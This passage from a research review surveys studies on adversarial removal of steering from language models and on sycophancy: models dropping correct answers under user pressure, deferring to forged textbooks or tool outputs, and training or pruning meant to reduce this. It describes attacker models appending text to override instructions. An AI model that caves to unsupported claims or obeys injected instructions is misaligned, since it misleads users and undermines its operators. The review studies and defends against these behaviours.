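Strengthening the legitimate instruction made every model harder to lure off topic, so here more steering reduced vulnerability. But all five models also rejected more of the questions they should have answered, although Dong and colleagues write that acceptance stayed stable or rose. The stronger prompt mostly raised the threshold for accepting any question. Discrimination between suitable and adversarial questions, calculated with signal-detection formulas, barely changed in the Qwen models and Olmo (from 1.08 to 1.12 in Qwen 2.5 14B, for example) and fell in Llama.

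### Steering through a separate channel

An ordinary language model receives instructions and everything else in one stream of text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, see this as a reason why steering by prompt is so easy to undo. Suppose a model has learned only from Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next word, it has to infer from the text so far which of the two it is continuing:

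P(word | text) = P(word | text, Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | text) + P(word | text, Reddit) × P(Reddit | text)

Adding a few Reddit-like sentences raises P(Reddit | text), which changes the style of what follows. If the model instead receives the label "Wikipedia" as a separate input, the added sentences can't change the label.

Conditional pretraining builds in such an input from the start. Castillo and colleagues cut web documents into short segments and used another model's internal signals to tag each segment with features of its content. Filtering and grouping left 844 tags. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has one part that reads tags and another that writes text. The writing part can use the tag reader's output but can't change it. During training, the researchers replaced the continuation at 15% of the joins between segments with text from elsewhere, so that the preceding text was often a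 poor guide and the model had to rely on the tags.

Mancelle-3B normally predicts the tags for its next segment by itself. A user steers it by pushing those predictions towards a chosen concept, using a set of examples or a one-sentence description.

To test the steering, the researchers asked models to work a concept, such as electrical circuits, into their answers to unrelated questions. A judge scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2. An attacker, itself a language model, then added text to the end of each question to make the concept disappear. It could propose up to eight endings per concept and kept those that lowered the score.

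| Model and steering method | Score before attack | Score after attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Pythia 2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Pythia 2.8B, prompt after extra training | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Mancelle-3B, tags from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, tags from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |

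Even the 26% and 19% figures make prompting look better than it was. Qwen and SmolLM3 score about 0.29 with no steering, so the attack removed almost all of prompting's effect. The replies became more fluent, so the attack didn't work by degrading the text. The most likely explanation is that the attacker's text was another instruction in the same stream, and models that readily followed the first instruction also readily followed the second. A single proposed ending halved their scores.

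With an ordinary prompt, steering had little effect on Pythia, so there was little for the attack to reduce. Compared with Qwen and SmolLM3, Pythia fits the hypothesis well, as model B does compared with model A. Mancelle-3B is more like model C, because it responded to legitimate steering about as strongly as Qwen and SmolLM3 did but hardly responded to the attack.

The most strongly steered model was the Pythia with extra training, which had learned from the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B but with the concept written into the prompt. After the attack, it kept 85% of its score and Mancelle-3B steered by examples kept 92%, though Pythia's score was still higher. Mancelle-3B did better under harsher attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 21 of Pythia's 47 steered concepts and 2 of Mancelle-3B's 37. When the attacker could also optimise numerical inputs that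 didn't have to match real words, Pythia's score fell to 0.56 and Mancelle-3B's to 1.06.

These models differ in more than their steering, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two versions with about 400 million parameters on the same data. After the attacks, the version with a separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary one scored at most 0.83. This comparison is much better evidence that the design made the difference.

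Attackers who could write directly into Mancelle-3B's internal signals still removed most of the steering. The model is also weak by current standards. It scored 35% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Qwen scored 57%, but it had over 20 times as much training text, and Pythia, with a more similar amount, scored only 39%. The attacks tried to remove a harmless topic, so they don't show how such a model would handle a forbidden request or a planted command. Developers of ordinary models are trying a less drastic remedy for the shared stream by training them to rank instructions by source.

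A search in December 2026 found no study that correlates prompt sensitivity, gain from prompting or steerability with attack success across models, though a single search could easily have missed one. The six rows from *Steerable by Design* can't substitute for such a study, because they come from only four base models and two of them use a different steering channel from the rest.

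## Do models that accept correction also give in to unsupported claims?

Claims about facts test the hypothesis more fairly than instructions to take a side, because a claim can be right or wrong. In the closest existing test, Shapira and colleagues examined whether models defer to users in particular or to any claim in the prompt.

The experiments tested four leading models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. The experiments on sources used only the questions that a model had answered correctly without help, with an added sentence backing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, it was always the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely.

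### Whose claim is it?

The sentence backed the same option each time but attributed it to a different source: the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool the model had called. Models abandoned right answers for every kind of source, but far more often for the credible ones than for the user, and more often for the user than for the friend. When the prompt said how often the source was right (20%, 50% or 90% of the time), models followed more accurate sources more often. When a professor and the user backed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user.

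Although it is sensible to give a textbook more weight than a hunch, the textbook was wrong in all of these tests, and a manipulator can invent a textbook as easily as a calculator like the one in Kawada and Kellis's prompts. Even the lookup tool is easy to fake, because for most models a user's report of its output worked nearly as well as the real output. A model that ranks sources by how reliable they sound is therefore better protected against an honest user's bad guess than against a forged citation. Documents that a model retrieves itself pose a related risk.

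Another experiment tested whether models agree with users to please them. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way.

That result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about who would read the reply. To check that models could use this information when it mattered, the researchers added a choice between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply. The result is good evidence that models don't adjust their factual answers to the audience they are told about. Training on human approval could still have created the habit of agreeing, because a habit can persist even when no user will read the reply.

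### Are Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 typical?

Shapira and colleagues compared Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and other models, including two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using claims that were right on half of the questions. Models that followed the user less also followed credible sources less. Opus 5 had low rates for both (21% for the user and 27% for a credible source), while Sonnet 5 had high rates (78% and 98%).

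This supports the hypothesis, but six models is a very small sample, and the four leading ones come from only two companies. The correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 concern drops within models, so they don't add to this comparison between models.

The averages also don't show how well each model told right claims from wrong ones. Opus 5's 27% could mean that it accepted 54% of the right claims and none of the wrong ones, which would be excellent judgment, or that it resisted right and wrong claims alike. Sonnet 5 clearly accepted claims too readily on these questions. Since it averaged 98%, it must have accepted about 96% of the wrong claims even if it accepted every right claim from a credible source.

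*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* provides a rough check on six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them wrong suggestions from the user or from "a Stanford professor". On questions the models had first answered correctly, those that gave in to the user more often also tended to give in to the professor more often. The correlation was about 0.73 when the models answered at once and 0.63 when they wrote out their reasoning. Both correlations point the same way as the result for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but with only six models, neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. Because all the suggestions were wrong, the comparison doesn't show whether models that give in more also benefit more from correct suggestions.

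### Removing 1,000 weights

Differences in confidence could explain the pattern across models, so Shapira and colleagues also looked for the cause within individual models. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B separately, they found weights that support sycophancy, removed them, and checked whether the model still accepted reliable corrections.

For each model they collected 512 exchanges in which a user talked it out of a right answer without giving any evidence. In half of them the user suggested a wrong option, and in the other half the user only doubted the right one. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to these replies. If ℓ is the loss, a number that is higher the less likely the model is to give a particular reply, then for a weight w

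predicted change in ℓ when w is set to zero = −w × (rate at which ℓ changes as w increases)

A weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.02 gives a predicted change of +0.01, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply slightly less likely. The researchers averaged each weight's predicted change over the 512 exchanges to get its pruning score.

Some of the weights with high scores might also be needed for ordinary work, so the researchers calculated how much removing each weight would change the replies to 512 neutral questions and general instructions, in either direction. In each of the model's weight matrices, they exempted from pruning the 0.005% of weights with the largest effect. Of the rest, they set to zero the 1,000 with the highest pruning scores relative to others in the same matrix, or about one in ten million of the model's weights. No exchange used in the selection contained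 a correct suggestion or a claim from an expert, textbook or tool.

Both models became less sycophantic. On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, the rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. The effect also held for phrasings and tactics not used in the selection. For example, when a user pushed back after the model had answered, Llama's rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and position changed almost nothing.

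The models kept most of their other abilities. Llama's score went from 57.0% to 57.7% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 61.6% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU and about as much on one of two programming tests. The models could also still learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, meaningless words replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, so a model had to work out each word's meaning from eight labelled reviews. Llama scored 90% before the removal and 88% after it, so the weights were not needed for in-context learning in general.

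But both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim added to the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, from the user | 5.6 → 3.6 (down 35%) | 16.4 → 9.4 (down 42%) |
| Right answer, from a reliable source | 6.1 → 2.9 (down 53%) | 24.9 → 18.7 (down 25%) |

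Removing the weights also weakened the response to reliable corrections from a textbook or an expert. This suggests that deference to users and useful updating depend on some of the same weights. If the weights had served only to defer to the user, removing them would not have changed the effect of those sources. The evidence is stronger than a comparison between models because the researchers changed only the weights.

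The table also suggests that the sharing is incomplete. In Qwen, the removal reduced the influence of false claims from the user more than that of true claims from reliable sources. In Llama, it did the opposite. Because the trade-off differed between two models of similar size, a more selective intervention may be possible.

Choosing the weights again from different examples gave a similar result. When Shapira and colleagues used only exchanges about claims from reliable sources, 30% of the 1,000 weights chosen in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection. Two random choices of 1,000 weights from billions would share almost none, and a selection based on plain factual recall shared only about 1%. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, which is roughly the most this method could be expected to find. An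 overlap of around a third is therefore far more than chance, but well short of what two samples of the same behaviour produce.

The shared mechanism seems to concern factual claims rather than agreeableness in general. After the removal, the models were about as likely as before to overpraise users' work and to side with them in personal conflicts.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a similar but much smaller side effect with a different method. Buchan adjusted the internal signals of Llama 3 8B along the direction that separates disagreement from agreement, then gave the model opposite opinions on the same topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On topics where the model had previously agreed with both sides, its agreement fell by 89%, while its agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. The two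 kinds of agreement produced largely distinct internal signals, but the adjustment couldn't change one without affecting the other.

Buchan's result doesn't contradict the pruning experiment, because a model that affirms that the Earth is round already has the right answer and isn't being corrected. Having that answer may have kept its agreement from falling further. But the distinct signals suggest that a better method could separate deference from warranted agreement.

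### Does room to reason break the link?

In their behavioural experiments, Shapira and colleagues always asked models for only the letter of the chosen option. Lee shows how much such a limit can matter by varying the amount small open models could write in reply to an empty challenge ("Are you sure?") before answering again.

| Model and test | Limit in tokens | Cave rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
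| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% |

With longer replies, the correction rate rose much more than the cave rate, which didn't rise in Qwen3-8B. Among the three models with full replies, the one that abandoned the most right answers also corrected the fewest wrong ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results are evidence against the hypothesis.

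OLMo-2's results also show that a letter-only test can be misleading. When the model had to answer the challenge immediately, it never changed its answer, right or wrong, but when it could write first, it abandoned about one right answer in five. Opus 5 might likewise have accepted more true claims, or fewer false ones, if it could have worked through the question first.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that written reasoning usually makes a model harder to mislead. On questions it had first answered correctly, Qwen 2.5 7B gave in to a wrong suggestion from a professor 84% of the time when it answered at once and 21% when it reasoned first. When the suggestion came from the user, the rate fell from 38% to 8%. Reasoning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet easier to mislead, raising its rate from 16% to 25% for the professor and from 8% to 17% for the user.

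*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges offering no evidence led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones, the opposite of Lee's result for the Qwen models. The kind of question may explain the difference, since a model given room to reason can redo a calculation but can't work out a date it never learned. Either way, challenges without evidence can't test whether a model would accept evidence.

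### Starting confidence in 56 models

A much larger study measured how far starting confidence accounts for resistance to false claims. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models from six families, with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each question had one right and one wrong option, and they used only questions where the model favoured the right one. They measured that preference as

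truth margin = log P(right option) − log P(wrong option)

where P is the probability the model gives to each option. A false claim reduces the margin, and the answer flips when the reduction is larger than the margin. A claim that takes away 3 flips an answer with a margin of 2 but not one with a margin of 5. Two models can therefore be equally easy to push and still give in at very different rates.

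The researchers used eight kinds of pressure towards the wrong option. Averaged over the models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a very sure user 47%, a random person's testimonial 46%, a bribe 33% and a very unsure user 17%. When the user claimed to be a professor but backed no answer, fewer than 1% flipped. Endorsing an answer, rather than the speaker's status alone, therefore caused the flips.

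De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. In 17 pairs, the tuned model was more robust under whichever kind of pressure affected it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Tuning clearly tended to help models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Results for smaller models were mixed, and when tuning did harm, the effect was usually much larger than the benefit elsewhere. It is therefore risky to generalise from a single pair, such as the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose opinions Jeong tested.

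On the same questions, the tuned models flipped 16.3% of the time and the untuned ones 23.3%. Almost all of this advantage came from greater confidence. Tuning raised the typical truth margin by 10.75, but pressure shifted the tuned models slightly more than the untuned ones. When De Marez and colleagues rescaled the shifts to account for the wider range of margins in tuned models, they found no clear difference in how susceptible the two kinds were to pressure.

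So starting confidence, the confound Shapira and colleagues raised, is real and can be large. If tuning also makes a model more confident in its wrong answers, the same tuning would make it harder to correct. De Marez and colleagues couldn't test this because they left out the questions models got wrong.

### Do any models do well on both?

The strongest current models are much better than these at solving problems on their own, so they may be able to check a claim instead of relying on who made it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as tutors in an engineering course, on 200 problems about the forces in trusses (frameworks of straight bars, as in many bridges). The models solved each problem alone, then judged a student's worked solution.

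Some of the solutions were correct, but the student insisted they were wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. The student also asked the model not to say that the work looked right. Other solutions contained a deliberate mistake, and the student asked only, "Is my work correct?" To score, a model had to confirm the work if it was correct, or name the step with the mistake if it wasn't.

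| Model | Solved alone | Confirmed correct work despite the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

All 13 models were good at finding mistakes. One kind was a sign error at the start of the solution, and in the other the student had confused bars being stretched with bars being squeezed. Eleven models located the sign error at least 95.7% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash located it 92.6% of the time. Opus 5 found every mistake of both kinds, and Gemini 4 Argon found every mistake of the second kind.

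The top four models in the table therefore did well at defending correct work and at spotting errors. They are the closest real examples so far of model C, which gains from good context and loses little to bad. Opus 5 judged nearly all the work correctly on the truss problems, where it could check it, so its low rates in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues are less likely to have come from stubbornness.

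Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain which models resisted the student. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than 90% of the problems but often rejected correct work. On problems each model had solved alone, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%.

However, the mistakes were in the student's work, so no model had to give up its own answer. The student also applied pressure only when the work was correct. A better test would have the same insistent student be right half the time. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't ask neutrally about correct work, so some rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault. And because nearly every model found nearly every mistake, the scores vary too little to show whether spotting errors and resisting pressure are correlated across models.

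The range of deference among current models is just as wide outside engineering. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. They varied how far the user seemed to believe each claim and screened out prompts that contained new evidence. AI judges then estimated, from the wording alone, how probable the user and the model each made the claim sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted

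log-odds in the model's reply = a + b × log-odds in the user's prompt

and the score is the average b times 100. A model with a score of 0 gives equal support to a claim whatever the user believes. With a score of 28, a model that would call a claim 50% likely for a neutral user would call it about 65% likely for a user who sounds 90% sure.

Among the leading models of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored almost 0 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. But all the models scored higher when the user set a task that took the claim for granted instead of discussing it. Fable 5 rose to 19, and the leading models ranged from 17 to 70. The exact scores also depend on which AI wrote the test prompts, though the ranking hardly changes. Botas and colleagues measured only unwarranted deference, so a model could score low either by weighing evidence well or by ignoring users altogether.

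### Training for warmth

Developers can also make a model more deferential without meaning to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

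The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged about 7 percentage points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Only about 4 of the 11 points are due to the false belief, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy.

Training on the same conversations in a cold, direct style had little effect on accuracy or improved it, so retraining alone doesn't explain why the warm models were less accurate. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

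The researchers compared each model with its own earlier version, so they can attribute the change to the training. A model can therefore become more vulnerable to false claims without becoming more capable. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the warm models were also quicker to accept true corrections. If they were, the training would have made them readier to change their answers in general. Otherwise, it would have made them more vulnerable to false claims without making them more responsive to true ones, as in diathesis-stress.

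## Can giving in be reduced without making a model stubborn?

If training for warmth can make a model give in more, other training should be able to make it give in less, but the model may then also ignore good reasons to change its answer. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early test of this with trivia questions, found that the outcome depends on which examples the training includes.

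The researchers had two small models debate each question. At every turn the models wrote several replies, so each debate branched into a tree of possible conversations. Some replies argued from logic, emotion or credibility, while others accepted or resisted the opponent's argument. A reply earned a point for giving the right answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. Replies therefore scored well for resisting a false claim or accepting a true one. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

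Some models were trained only on examples of resisting persuasion, some only on examples of accepting it, and some on equal numbers of both. In the test, half the debates pushed a model from a right answer to a wrong one, and half did the reverse.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 62% |
| Trained only to accept | 42% | 66% |
| Trained only to resist | 51% | 14% |
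| Trained on both | 80% | 69% |

Training only to resist stopped the model from accepting good arguments and didn't improve its resistance in these debates. On a separate misinformation test, it reduced how often the model adopted false claims from 61% to 15%. Some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all, and average accuracy before any challenge fell from 73% to 44%. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same training did raise the share of right answers kept from 27% to 55%, but the share of corrections accepted fell from 59% to 19%.

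Training on both kinds of example made both Llama models better at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections. The 70B model's discrimination, calculated with the signal-detection formulas, rose from about 0.4 to 1.3. Mistral 7B kept 53% of its right answers, up from 25%, but accepted only 59% of corrections, down from 66%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the trained Llama 3.1 8B's decisions about whether to change its answer, almost entirely from the probability the model assigned to each of the two answers. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the model had learned to check a proposed answer against its existing knowledge, which is a good defence against a confident liar. But this is not the same as learning to weigh evidence, and it can't help the model much with facts that are new to it.

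Balanced training also made the 70B model a better debate partner. Before this training, when it debated an 8B model and answered first, it was also the first to receive the other's arguments, and the weaker model often led it to worse answers. This speaking order lowered the pair's accuracy by 82% of the accuracy gap between the two models. After the training, the loss fell to 18% of the gap.

### Guesses and reference notes

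*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models caved after a user's wrong guess and how often they corrected their answers after a reference note that supported the right one. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and algebra problems. These are the averages before any training.

| Model | Cave rate | Correction rate, neutral note | Correction rate, same note as the user's claim |
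|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The models that caved more also corrected themselves more, as the hypothesis predicts, and the ranking is the same for the cave rate and both correction rates. When the note is neutral, the rankings also match within three of the four sets of questions, and in the fourth only Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 change places. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, so the overall match is suggestive rather than strong evidence.

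The size of the trade-off matters more than the order. Qwen3's cave rate is 56 points lower than Llama 3.2's, but its correction rate is only 10 points lower. If the models differed only in their thresholds, Qwen3's correction rate would be about 11% under the signal-detection formulas, not 54%. Most of Qwen3's extra resistance therefore comes with little loss of correction.

The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because any wrong answer counts as caving but only the right answer counts as correction. The questions to correct also differed between models, because each model had only its own wrong answers to correct. And since the notes always supported the right answer, a high correction rate could come from good judgment or from accepting any note.

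### Training on one behaviour or both

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways: to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong answers when given a note, and to do both. Four models and four sets of questions gave 16 results for each kind of training. The last column shows mixed results, where one measure improved while another got worse.

| Training aim | Achieved | Mixed results |
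|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | 12 of 16 | 9 of those 12 |
| Accept evidence | 13 of 16 | 7 of those 13 |
| Both | 10 of 16 | 7 of all 16 |

The worst case was Llama 3.1 on true-or-false claims. Training it to resist pressure lowered its cave rate by 33 points and its correction rate by 54. On algebra, training it to accept evidence raised its correction rate after a neutral note by 15 points, but also raised its cave rate by 12.

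These counts make the trade-off look more uniform than it was. A result counted as mixed if either of the two correction rates fell, even slightly. For Llama 3.2 on obscure facts, one correction rate fell by 1.2 points, so the result was mixed even though the other rose by 5 points and the cave rate fell by 28. On the same questions, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure substantially improved both behaviours.

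Joint training gave mixed results in seven cases but improved every measure in the other nine. On true-or-false claims, where resistance training had greatly reduced Llama 3.1's rate of correction, joint training cut caving by 26 points and raised correction by 1 point with the neutral note and by 10 with the user's claim. As in the earlier experiment on debates, much of the stubbornness came from training on one behaviour and leaving out the other.

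Qwen3 was the exception. Training it to resist pressure raised its cave rate on all four sets of questions, by between 4.5 and 17.4 points. Joint training achieved both aims on only one set. Qwen3 had less room to improve because it rarely caved to begin with, but the training method mattered too. When Ma and colleagues trained it to resist pressure by imitating good replies, without contrasting them with bad ones, its cave rate fell on three of the four sets, by up to 7 points.

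That simpler method produced a similar pattern overall. Resistance training achieved its aim in 13 of 16 cases, with mixed results in nine of them, and joint training gave mixed results in six of 16. The trade-off is therefore not limited to DPO, although its severity varies widely between models and tasks.

### Do caving and correction use the same parts of a model?

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron, one of the small units inside a model, changed the balance between the right and the wrong answer when a user applied pressure and when a note supplied evidence. In the models they studied, between 38% and 90% of the 50 neurons with the most effect under pressure were also among the top 50 for evidence. Two random selections would have shared less than 0.03%.

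They also compared the overall shift that each message caused in the model's internal signals. The cosine between two shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged across layers, the cosine ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model and the questions.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers measured each shift by comparing a conversation that had a second message with one that didn't, so both shifts include the effect of receiving any second message. A control message with neither pressure nor evidence, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have shown how much of the overlap came from that effect. Some of the shared neurons may also just help write out an answer, since the top neurons were most concentrated in the final layer in three of the four models.

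Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between the signals for caving and for correction, but discarded the result because the same calculation with shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. The pruning experiment by Shapira and colleagues is better evidence of shared machinery, because responses to reliable sources were weaker after they removed weights selected for sycophancy.

### What longer replies change

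Lee's experiment on empty challenges varied only how much a model could write in reply. The model first chose an answer without any reasoning. After the challenge, it wrote a reply up to the limit, and Lee then forced it to choose again, even if the reply had broken off mid-calculation. Raising the limit from 96 tokens (pieces of words) to 1,024 increased Qwen3-4B's correction rate from 12.3% to 43.2%, while its cave rate rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%.

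The shorter limit was far too low. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, half of Qwen3-4B's replies were at least 396 tokens long. Even with a limit of 256, 83% were cut off. In that run, finished replies corrected 47% of wrong answers, compared with 19% for unfinished ones, though the unfinished replies may have come from harder questions.

Lee reports only the rates, but the signal-detection formulas convert them into discrimination and threshold. The challenge and the model are the same at every length, so discrimination here means how well the model distinguishes its own wrong answers from its right ones.

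| Model and test | Short limit | Discrimination, short → long | Threshold, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 1.0 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 1.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.9 |

More room to reason mainly made the Qwen models better at finding their mistakes. It had much less effect on their general readiness to abandon an answer. OLMo-2 barely improved, but its replies were usually short, and the lower length limit had cut off only 31% of them.

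The challenge itself may have had no effect. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so they might have corrected just as many answers if Lee had politely asked them to think again. Lee didn't include that comparison, so the result shows the benefit of a longer reply, but not that users should challenge the model.

### When is a challenge worth making?

Lee's formula for the change in accuracy after a challenge also shows when one is worth making. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, k the cave rate and c the correction rate, then

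change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a is 0.66, so the change is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, a gain of 5.7 points. The change is positive when (1 − a) × c is larger than a × k, and rearranging gives the break-even rule

a < c / (c + k)

With long replies, Qwen3-4B breaks even at 76%, well above its actual accuracy of 66%. With short replies it breaks even at 59%, so the same challenge lowers its accuracy by 1.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 with long replies breaks even at 74% and started at 77%. It lost 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

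The rule becomes harder to meet as models become more accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. Challenging every answer then improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

Lee's rule is true by arithmetic, but applying it requires the right value of a, the share of challenged answers that are right. This can differ from the model's overall accuracy because people don't challenge answers at random. If a model is right 90% of the time, and users challenge half of its wrong answers but only a tenth of its right ones, then a is 64%. If an attacker challenges only right answers, a is 1 and any caving is a loss.

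### Why steering removed both behaviours

Activation steering can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Lee recorded Qwen3-4B's internal signals just after the challenge and took the average difference between cases where it then kept a right answer and cases where it abandoned one. Adding enough of that difference to one layer cut caving from 6.1% to zero. But the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

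Lee collected these answers without letting the model reason, so it had no chance to work out which first answers were wrong. The steering adjustment made the model more inclined to keep its first answer in every case, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rates of caving and correction still fell together after Lee subtracted the part of the signal that caving shared with correction. In Qwen3-8B, even random adjustments moved both rates together, perhaps because any disturbance affects answers that are already close to changing.

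A selective version would steer the model to keep its answer only when that answer was right. Lee trained a classifier to predict from the model's signals whether the answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rate the right one higher 81% of the time. But using it to decide when to steer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas knowing exactly which answers were right would have raised it by 6.9 points.

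Free replies take much longer to generate, so Lee tested steering with them only on OLMo-2, where the learned adjustment did no better than a random one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether steering would also suppress correction in a model that could reason in its reply.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate correction from caving by removing from each steering direction whatever it shared with the other. The number of settings that improved correction without increasing caving rose from five to ten, out of 36. But the test had only 120 questions. In the best setting for Llama 3.1, the model abandoned five fewer right answers, corrected three more wrong ones after a neutral note, and corrected one more when the note was presented as the user's claim. With so many settings to choose from, improvements this small could easily be luck.

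Changing the prompt can reduce sycophancy more selectively than steering does. In a steering experiment, Buchan asked Llama 3 8B to act as a friend in a casual conversation. On the topics where the model was sycophantic, it agreed with either side of an argument 93% of the time. When Buchan removed the friend role and just asked whether the model agreed with the statement, that figure fell to 5%, and the model agreed with correct statements of well-established fact 100% of the time. Adding steering to the plain prompt cut agreement with those correct statements to 70%.

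The prompt worked so well partly because the original prompt had encouraged agreement. In Lee's experiment, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate, at least with short replies.

Better targets for steering may exist. Buchan suggests adjusting individual attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes work that steered models towards a doubtful or scrutinising persona instead of directly away from sycophancy. This achieved 68% to 98% of the usual reduction in sycophancy and preserved accuracy when the user was right. If that result holds on other models, this is the steering method that most clearly avoids the trade-off.

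### Do the results hold for larger models and other challenges?

All the models that Ma and Lee tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results may not hold for larger models, since De Marez and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models had more confidence in the truth and shifted less under pressure. Lee's challenge was also unusual in giving the model nothing to evaluate. Two studies partly address these gaps.

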